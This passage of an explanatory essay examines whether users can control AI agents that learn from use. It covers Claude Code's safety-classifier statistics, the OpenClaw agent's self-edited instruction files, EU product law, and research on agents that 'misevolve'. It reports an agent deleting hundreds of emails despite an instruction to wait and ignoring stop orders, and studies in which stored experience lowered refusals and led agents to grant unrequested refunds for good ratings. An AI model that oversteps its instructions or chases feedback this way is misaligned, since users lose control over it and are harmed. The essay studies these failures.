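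Anthropic tested the launch version of the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' real actions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In a task of 100 such actions, the chance of at least one wrong block would be about a third. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to take another route. Missed dangers are more serious. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and it let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

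The chance that the classifier misses at least one overstep during a long task depends on how often the agent oversteps. It is 17 per cent if the agent oversteps once, 43 per cent if it does so three times, and 84 per cent if it does so ten times. The last two figures depend on the misses being independent, but misses may cluster, since a classifier that has misread a user's request once may misread it again. If the agent oversteps once in 1,000 actions, about one 100-action task in 60 would include an overstep that the classifier missed.

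Auto mode did far better than the testers on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while they stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding a typical tester's judgement to the classifier's would have caught almost nothing extra. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes that it would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads.

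Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manual-approval sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. It also covers only flagged sessions, so a difference in what gets flagged could explain some of the gap.

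Anthropic said at launch that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The August results describe typical users, so they don't contradict this. But the new default also applies to careful users unless they change it. Anthropic justified the switch partly by how often people approve prompts, so hurried users' habits helped determine the default for everyone. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, and users can return to Manual mode with a keystroke. Alexa's customers got less than this when Amazon began rewriting their requests.

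Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although in February Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight. A classifier can replace asking the user whether an action is dangerous, but it can't determine which of two acceptable designs the user would prefer.

Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break a limit until the user lifts it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. OpenClaw, a personal agent, lost an instruction to ask first in much the same way. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permission rule.

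### Whether a predicted yes is consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but hadn't said it could overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", which leaves open whether repeated approvals would count as consent.

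Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict people's decisions from such patterns. About 200 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share, for instance when booking a trip. They could say yes or no, either once or permanently. The researchers gave a language model each person's past decisions, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. They tested it only on the permanent decisions.

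The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent of the time for the roughly 26 per cent of requests where the model was most confident. Always predicting yes would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because participants approved that share of the requests in the test. Without any record of a person's past decisions, the model was right only 66.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points once it had the person's answers about one to four tasks.

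It also granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused, so about seven in every 100 requests it granted were ones people had refused. By Horvitz's rule, a 93 per cent chance that the person would agree justifies acting only if an unwanted disclosure is less than about 13 times as bad as a wanted one is good. That condition could well hold for someone's taste in music but not for their bank details.

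Better prediction would not solve every problem, because people's decisions were often mistaken. When the assistant wrongly presented data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2 per cent of the time. A model that predicted these decisions perfectly would repeat the mistakes, and users would no longer see the request that might have made them reconsider.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applied a similar idea to a coding agent. Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. It compares the score with two thresholds to decide whether to act silently, act and add a line to its summary, or ask first. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after five approvals, and more likely to ask about a sensitive one after three refusals. Maes's mail agents also used two thresholds, but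 users set them themselves. Hedwig's users can inspect what it has learned, revoke a single preference and set limits that learning can't override.

There is little evidence so far that Hedwig works. Shukla and colleagues trained it on 20 invented decisions and tested it on 11 operations. For an imaginary cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that a language model judged to need a question, plus two that didn't. For a permissive one, it asked four unnecessary questions. No real developer used it for long enough to show whether it would learn what they want or only what they usually do.

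Salerno and colleagues consider that difference crucial. People reported clicking through familiar prompts or approving things because they were in a rush, so repeated approval may reflect tiredness instead of preference. A system that learns from such approvals will ask less often, giving the user fewer chances to correct it. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it discount hasty approvals, but the tests didn't cover this.

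A prediction that the user would approve an action is therefore evidence of what they would say, but it isn't consent. It comes closer to consent if the user has knowingly let the system decide about that kind of action, can see what it decided and can undo the result. That may be enough for edits to a test file. If the action can't be undone, acting on the prediction takes away the user's chance to say no this time, even if the prediction is correct.

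Asking people doesn't guarantee a considered answer either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people without software backgrounds write their own rules about actions such as spending, sending and deleting. They report that participants set most of these rules to "ask", and that the rules blocked less overreach than automated review or asking for approval of every action. In most cases where the simulated agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action.

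## OpenClaw: an assistant that writes its own instructions

Claude Code's permission rules are kept outside the model, which can't change them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps most of its instructions in ordinary text files that the agent itself can edit. Its user can read those files, which nobody can do with a model's weights, but the agent may have rewritten them since the user last looked.

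### What runs on the user's machine

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a security study, describes OpenClaw as running on its owner's computer with full access to the system. OpenClaw uses a large language model such as Claude or Gemini, and it can reach the owner's email, files and financial services. The owner talks to it through a chat app such as Telegram.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes "hatching", the first step in setting up OpenClaw. The agent asks what its name is, how it should write and how to address its owner, then saves the answers in text files. These files change how the model uses its existing abilities but don't add new ones.

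| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Working rules, including when to ask first | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, written as orders | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private chats with the owner |
| Daily notes | What happened each day | The last two days in a new session, older ones by search |
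| Skills | Procedures for particular jobs | When a job calls for one |

*ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the text the model starts a session with as C₀ = W ∥ u, where W is the content of the stored files, u is the user's message, and ∥ joins the two. Because the agent can write to W, a sentence it adds in one session becomes part of its instructions in later ones.

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent do anything the user asked for, including sending messages, but tells it to ask before taking public or outbound actions that the user did not request. The template also tells the agent to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson, so the agent is supposed to keep revising the file that contains the rule about asking first.

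The agent can also write skills. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* describes how corrections and repeated workflows become step-by-step procedures. In June 2026, automatic proposals were off by default, and new skills needed approval. In a later version, OpenClaw can save what it learns directly, or save a draft for review if the user chooses "propose mode". It also archives learned skills unused for 30 days and shortens one oversized skill a day.

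OpenClaw acts without waiting for a message from the user. The template suggests checking for urgent email and upcoming events two to four times a day, which comes to 56 to 112 checks in four weeks.

### One preference, from a chat to a booking

Suppose a user who has asked OpenClaw to handle their appointments writes in March, "No calls or appointments before ten, the baby isn't sleeping."

The agent may record this at once in USER.md. The template requires preferences to be written as orders beginning with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", so the entry might read "Never book anything before 10:00". One version of OpenClaw's format put the observation date above each order, but the present template omits dates. The date and the mention of the baby would remain only in the daily note for March, if the agent wrote them down at all.

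If the remark reaches only the daily note, a background process decides what happens to it. Like OpenAI, the project calls this "dreaming". By default it runs at 3 a.m. and scores each candidate on six signals. The heaviest are relevance (0.30) and frequency (0.24), followed by the variety of searches that returned the candidate and how recent it is (0.15 each). A candidate must also have come up a minimum number of times and in a minimum number of different searches. A language model then chooses what to add, merge or replace in MEMORY.md. None of the six signals listed in OpenClaw's documentation on dreaming measures how bad it would be to forget something. A preference that matters twice a year could therefore score lower than a trivial one that comes up every day.

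In May, a scheduled check finds an email from the dentist offering an appointment at nine or three. The model receives the email together with the instruction in USER.md and books three. The baby sleeps well by then, so the user would have preferred nine. But the booking looks sensible, so nothing prompts the user to ask why the model chose that time.

A user who does wonder can open USER.md, find the line and change it in under a minute. The agent picks up the edit even in a session that is already running. This is more direct than editing ChatGPT's memory summary, because the user edits the text the model receives instead of a description of what the system has stored.

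### The inbox incident of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described OpenClaw's best-known failure in posts on X on 23 February 2026. She had been trying the agent on a small test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

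Yue ordered the agent to stop from her phone, but her messages had no effect. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that she posted screenshots of them. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She killed the agent's processes there by hand, according to *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. A stop order sent by chat works only if the software acts on it while the agent is busy, whereas ending the process doesn't depend on the model.

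The instruction, the deletions and the failed stop orders come from Yue's own account and screenshots, but she inferred the cause. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's article, she believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. She thinks the agent lost her instruction as a result. The OECD's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which an AI system summarised, says the agent ignored her rule, but if Yue is right, the model no longer had that rule.

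Her explanation is plausible, since OpenClaw had automatic compaction on by default that month. But the instruction might still have been in the model's context when it deleted the emails. The session transcript, where OpenClaw saves each summary, could help settle this by showing whether a compaction came before the first deletion and whether the summary kept her limit. Particle.news reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction and apologised, but a model can write such an apology from the user's complaint alone.

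### How compaction can drop an instruction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw has a model summarise the older part, and the agent then works from that summary and the unchanged recent messages.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 60 emails needs 30,000 tokens, so the user's instruction stays in the window. In a real inbox, about 400 emails would fill the window. The instruction is among the oldest messages by then, so it is condensed into the summary, which might keep the task but leave out the user's limit on it: "The user wants to clear the inbox. Found 180 emails to archive or delete."

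If this is what happened to Yue, she could not have predicted the failure from weeks of good results on the test inbox, because it was too small to cause the failure. Extending an agent's permissions after a run of successes on small tasks works only if those tasks can fail in the same ways as large ones.

The project's current software does more to preserve what users say. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the summarising model receives up to 160,000 characters of a long conversation, with a quarter reserved for the user's older messages. Each message can take up to 2,000 characters, so at least 20 fit, and an instruction as short as Yue's should usually reach the model. OpenClaw also keeps a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions.

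Instructions can still disappear. If a summary fails its quality checks, OpenClaw may store an incomplete one, a fallback the documentation calls "deliberately lossy". The user gets a warning when this happens, but routine compaction runs silently unless the user changes a setting. The full conversation stays on disk, so the user can find the lost instruction later, though the agent may have acted without it by then.

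OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction. This might preserve an instruction, but only as text that the model may not follow. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* acknowledges that memory "does not enforce policy" and refers users to approval settings. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an approval manager that can hold a high-risk action until the user authorises it. This kind of control, or a mail connection that can read but not delete, would protect an inbox even if the model lost all of the user's instructions.

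### Agents tested before and after gaining experience

Yue's agent probably lost an instruction, but agents can also go wrong by gaining one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found this by testing agents before and after they had accumulated experience.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent before the bug fixing to 54.4 per cent afterwards, although its weights had not changed.

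A second experiment examined actions that users had not asked for or would not want. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one example, refunds had earned good ratings, so the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't requested one. In another, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well in the past over the interests of the people involved in more than 60 per cent of cases, but never did so when the histories were removed.

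The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then became much worse. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the logs suggest how a model can turn a single episode into a rule.

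They also used software to redesign an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, to improve its scores on coding tasks. After 20 rounds, the workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best. The selection step tended to favor more detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was for harmful code.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a remedy |
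|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Histories with feedback | Answers against people's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Redesigned workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For the first two rows, the researchers instructed the assistant to treat memories as reference material and decide independently. For the third, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety. These instructions helped in all three cases, but never came close to restoring the original behaviour.

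Reusing tools also caused problems. The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, the first harmless and the second a possible security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, because the tool they had made was faulty or they used it without the necessary checks. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool to find names, phone numbers and similar details in customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. OpenClaw's skills carry a similar risk, since a procedure that suited one job may not suit the next.

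Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples. The best model refused 7.28 per cent of them. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69 per cent, which would still let about 115 through.

### How far the experiments resemble ordinary use

These results show that stored experience can change behaviour it never mentions, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens to people using a personal agent. Most users don't ask for harmful programs. Shao and colleagues also wrote the 40 histories themselves to make a bad shortcut look successful, whereas a real history would contain mixed results and complaints. Comparing an agent that has stored strategies with one that has none also doesn't show whether those strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long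 block of coding advice would have done so.

In the customer service cases, the customers who rated the refunds didn't pay for them. OpenClaw's owner usually gives the feedback and also lives with the result, so they have more reason to object when the agent oversteps. But they may not notice if it does so in an email to someone else.

Agents that modify themselves are also used outside benchmarks. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes running several that install the tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn. Without such notes, agents would perform worse, since stored rules greatly improved the success rate in the banking test by Tablan and colleagues.

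The 2026 studies of OpenClaw itself focus on attackers. *Your Agent, Their Asset* examines how the agent's self-updated files expose it to attack, and *ZoneClaw* proposes dividing memory into zones to limit the damage. OpenClaw now records where its notes came from and keeps material from untrusted sources out of the nightly rewriting. This should help against planted memories, but it might not stop an agent from learning to give refunds too freely, because the agent could learn that from the real reactions of people it is supposed to trust.

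### Reading, comparing and restoring the files

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains that a user can open and edit the files from the settings. If the computer has Git, a version-control program, new installations also start with a repository for the files. The user can then see which lines changed between two dates and restore one file without changing the others. Cursor describes nothing comparable for Composer.

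Git can restore only versions that someone has saved, however, and OpenClaw leaves the timing of saves to the user's instructions. As a separate safeguard for the nightly rewriting, the software stores the previous MEMORY.md before changing it. It also records the number of additions, merges and replacements, with short highlights, in a file called DREAMS.md.

By default, the software also rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the existing entries. This limit applies to each night separately, so if MEMORY.md had 40 entries and gained no new ones, rewrites could cut it to 30, then 23, then 18 in three nights. That is unlikely, but a user who checks once a month could find more than a quarter of the entries gone.

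According to the documentation, there is "no hidden state" because the agent remembers only what it saves to disk. This is true in a narrow sense, but some of what it saves, including a search index and the scores used in dreaming, is in a database that most people could not read. Also, if MEMORY.md grows too long, the model receives only a shortened copy, so a user may check a line in the full file that the model never receives. Users can run a command to see how much of each file reaches the model.

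Even a user who reads every note may not foresee what the agent will do. The note "Customers who receive refunds give high ratings" could be accurate, but the user would have to guess that the agent will start offering refunds to people who haven't asked. Restoring the file afterwards removes the note but doesn't recover the money already refunded.

### Who reads them in practice

Nobody seems to have measured how many OpenClaw users read these files. People who install OpenClaw on their own computers are probably more technical than most, and some will check the files regularly. But Claude Code's users rarely refuse the prompts it shows them, and reading AGENTS.md takes more initiative because users have to open the file without being prompted.

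OpenClaw's defaults also now require less user approval. In a version from July 2026, dreaming was off unless the user turned it on. Dreaming now runs by default, while most people are asleep.

OpenClaw's "Today" view makes proposed skills much easier to review. It shows them one at a time and lets the user choose "Use it", "Tweak it" or "Skip", as OpenClaw explains in a blog post. The user sees a short text before it takes effect, which is the best time to catch a mistake. But people may start accepting proposals by habit, as they do with approval prompts, and they never get the choice if the agent saves skills directly.

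Edits to existing instructions get less attention. A third-party guide, it-huset's *Phase 2 — Memory & Search*, says the agent should tell the user when it changes SOUL.md. The current AGENTS.md template encourages the agent to add rules as it learns what works, but has no instruction to announce them. OpenClaw could send the user a weekly message listing every line added to or removed from AGENTS.md and USER.md, with an option to restore the old version. Most weeks this would take a minute to read. A small program should produce the list by comparing saved versions, because an agent that has lost track of an instruction can't be relied on to report the loss.

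## European Union law on products that keep learning

OpenClaw's owner can restore an old version of its instructions, but most users of commercial assistants depend on the maker to decide what the assistant learns and when it changes. European Union law limits what the maker can decide alone. Two EU laws refer directly to products that keep learning after sale, and others cover changes to digital services and the use of people's data for training.

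Suppose a user takes two tablets a day for high blood pressure and has a personal assistant that has always reordered 56 at a time, enough for four weeks. The maker then retrains the assistant on customers' reactions. Many customers had reduced their orders because they still had tablets at home, so the new version learns to order less. It orders 28 tablets, and the user runs out after two weeks and ends up in hospital. If it had ordered 112, the user would only have lost some money.

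### What the AI Act requires of systems that learn

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system whose weights never change can also count. Learning doesn't by itself bring an assistant under the Act's strictest rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems.

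Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For the medicine order, this could mean showing the new quantity next to the old one and allowing time to cancel. An approval prompt alone might not be enough, since Claude Code's users rarely refuse such prompts.

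Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. Suppose most customers accept the smaller delivery without comment, and the maker's software logs each acceptance as a success. The next round of training then makes small orders even more likely. A provider might argue that a wrong quantity is a mistake and not a bias, so the duty may be narrower than it appears.

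The Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned learning. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

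The maker could, for example, document that the assistant may learn to order up to three days early or late but must order the prescribed quantity. The assistant could then learn to order on Mondays without a new assessment. Learning to halve the quantity would fall outside the plan, and would probably count as a substantial modification because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the planned changes, so the people running the system can find out beforehand what it may learn. This would make a learning system much more predictable, provided that the plan is more specific than "order quantities may adapt to use".

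### Why most personal assistants fall outside these duties

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

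Reordering tablets isn't one of the uses in Annex III. The assistant could come under Annex I if it were a medical device, which depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do. An app that calculates doses might well qualify, but a general assistant that repeats last month's order probably doesn't.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified what a safety component is. The term includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience. The missing tablets endangered the user's health, but the assistant would still have to be part of a product that Annex I covers and that needs an independent assessment.

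The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. A system could therefore lose its exemption through learning, although its provider might argue that nobody had changed the design.

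Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. According to the Act's preamble, this monitoring helps providers deal with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must report serious incidents, including those that seriously damage someone's health.

The maker of an ordinary assistant must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but knowing this doesn't help them foresee a halved order. Another law, the General Product Safety Regulation, requires consumer products to be safe and includes learning functions among the things to assess. How far the regulation covers software sold by itself is less clear.

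### Product liability for what an assistant has learned

The user in hospital would get more help from the European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under it, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if they can't prove negligence. Article 4 includes software among products. Member states had to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026.

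The new directive's rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026". Under that wording, neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December, because the old one covers only products from before that date. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this.

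An assistant first sold in 2025 would normally come under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. But under the new directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as made available when it is modified, even if the change comes from an AI system's continuous learning. A learned change that creates a new hazard could therefore bring an older assistant under the new rules.

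Article 7 defines a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

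The manufacturer also cannot rely on the assistant having worked properly when the user first got it. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so the rule would probably cover an assistant that learns on the user's own device, as long as the manufacturer can still update it.

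The maker might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Some countries may exclude this defence. It might succeed for an obscure fault in a large model, but a test with a few hundred repeat orders would probably have revealed the wrong quantities.

The user must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which is difficult when nobody can read the model's weights. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to comply, or if the user shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try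 to rebut any of these presumptions. Halving an order for someone whose prescription hasn't changed looks like an obvious malfunction, but it would be harder to judge whether an assistant had malfunctioned if it flattered someone into a bad decision.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault. If the assistant had asked "Order 28 tablets?" and the user had clicked yes, the maker would probably argue that the user was at fault. A court might reasonably reply that a design that relies on people reading every prompt is itself unsafe. A mistake by the pharmacy would not reduce what the maker owes the user.

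The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not money spent on unwanted purchases, such as the 56 tablets. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company couldn't claim for a work database its coding agent deleted. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could claim for the resulting losses. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, which may matter for users of agents like OpenClaw.

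### Notice of changes and the right to leave

*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers consumer contracts for digital services. Article 19 sets conditions for changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to the required standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The supplier must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it.

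If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the supplier must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must explain what will change, when, and what the consumer can do about it. The consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the supplier lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and it still meets the required standard. ChatGPT's users could not keep the earlier version when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

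The directive's preamble gives adapting to a new technical environment or to more users as examples of valid reasons, along with other important operational reasons. Improving a service by learning from its customers might count, but the directive doesn't settle this.

Article 19 works best when the supplier knows what it is changing. In the example, the maker thinks it is releasing better order suggestions, so it might announce "smarter reordering", and the user would discover the real change when the tablets ran out. OpenAI similarly underestimated its GPT-4o update. Frequent updates are also a problem. If an assistant changes every day, each change may be minor even though the difference over a year is large, and the directive doesn't specify whether to add them up.

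The user has a stronger claim once the assistant has made the mistake. Throughout the contract, the service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, and a defective update breaches this duty. The maker must fix the fault free of charge within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the user can ask for a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. In a dispute, the maker must prove that the service met this standard. National law determines whether the user can also recover the cost of the unwanted tablets.

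The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a professional programmer who objects to changes in Cursor. It covers paid services, and free ones if the consumer provides personal data that the supplier uses for more than delivering the service or meeting legal duties. Training a model that all users share probably counts as such a use. A free user who refuses training might therefore lose the directive's protection if the supplier uses their data only to deliver the service or meet legal duties. An assistant that comes with a smart speaker generally falls under separate rules on the sale of goods.

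### Why erasing a chat leaves the weights unchanged

Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" to use their data instead of asking for consent. The person must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with Gemini chats, so users in the EU can object. For Gemini's Memory, Google relies on consent, which users can withdraw at any time.

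Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as after a successful objection, or when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. A company can delete a stored chat, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

A simple model shows why. Suppose it has one weight, its guess at the right number of tablets, which starts at 56. Each chat moves the guess halfway to the number in that chat. Clara's chat mentions 28 tablets, which lowers the guess to 42. Ben's also mentions 28 and lowers it to 35. If Clara has her chat erased, the guess stays at 35. Reversing her step of 14 would give 49, which is also wrong, because Ben's chat alone would have moved the guess from 56 to 42. To get 42, the maker has to go back to 56 and train again on Ben's chat only.

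A large model has billions of weights, and each step of training depends on the earlier ones. To remove one chat exactly, the maker would have to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it and repeat the rest of the training. Researchers are developing approximations that take less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that these have removed everything. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a user's data stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. The terms announced in the US case over children's Alexa recordings had a similar limit. Lawyers disagree about whether weights can contain personal data. If they can, the right to erasure might extend to them.

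Even perfect erasure of the user's data wouldn't have protected them in the example, because the assistant had learned from other customers to order less. The GDPR lets people withdraw their own data, but it doesn't give them a right to an assistant that hasn't learned from other people's data.

### How users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can refuse training

All three companies offer a setting for this on personal accounts:

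| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Help improve our AI models" | "Keep Activity" |
| Default | On | New users choose at sign-up | On for adults |
| Effect of turning it off | New chats stay out of training | New and stored chats stay out of future training | Future chats stay out of training |
| What else the user loses | Chat history stays | No other loss stated | Saving of new chats and most connected apps |
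| How long the company keeps chats | Saved chats stay until deleted; temporary ones up to 30 days | Deleted chats up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the setting is off; up to three years if a person has reviewed them |

ChatGPT and Gemini differ mainly in what users lose by refusing to let their chats be used for training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that people who opt out keep their chat history. Google says that turning off Keep Activity in Gemini also disconnects Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps and other services. Someone whose assistant tracks refills in Google Calendar would have to give that up to keep future chats out of training. They could instead send Google an objection under the GDPR, but Google might refuse it.

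*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, and that its new 2025 terms allowed training unless they turned it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Requiring everyone to choose is better than a default that people may never notice, though some will click through the prompt as they do with others.

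None of these settings covers every use. Anthropic may still use chats that its safety systems have flagged to improve its safety models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* OpenAI may train on sessions in its Daybreak security programme even if the user has opted out. Google's activity settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

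Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat feedback separately. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, they also share up to 24 hours of earlier chats, which Google may keep for three years. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years.

### When each law applies to the medicine order

| Law | Before the change | At the change | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the assistant is high-risk | The provider plans what it may learn and designs it for oversight | New assessment if the modification is substantial | The provider reports serious incidents |
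| GDPR | Users can object to training on their data | No right to refuse the new version | Users can have stored chats erased |
| Digital Content Directive | The contract must allow changes and give a valid reason | Notice, and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor | Repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
| Product liability directive | No direct duty | No direct duty | Compensation for the injury |

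If the assistant isn't high-risk, the user's strongest rights begin after the harm has happened, in this case after the tablets have run out. Liability might still prevent some harm, because a maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to check order quantities before it releases an update. This incentive is strongest when a single order causes a serious injury, and much weaker when a learned change makes a million users each lose a few euros or a little time, since few of them would sue.

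## Whether a user can have meaningful control over a learning assistant

Compensation for a halved medicine order arrives after the harm and doesn't help the user prevent the next mistake. For that, the user needs control over the assistant. The usual argument that learning takes this control away has four premises:

1. To control an assistant, a user must be able to foresee what it will do with a command.
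2. That foresight depends on a stable link between the command and the action.
3. Learning from use changes the link.
4. Makers seldom tell users how it has changed.

If all four claims are true, learning from use reduces the user's control. Each is true for some assistants and some requests, but each faces a serious objection.

### Objections to the four premises

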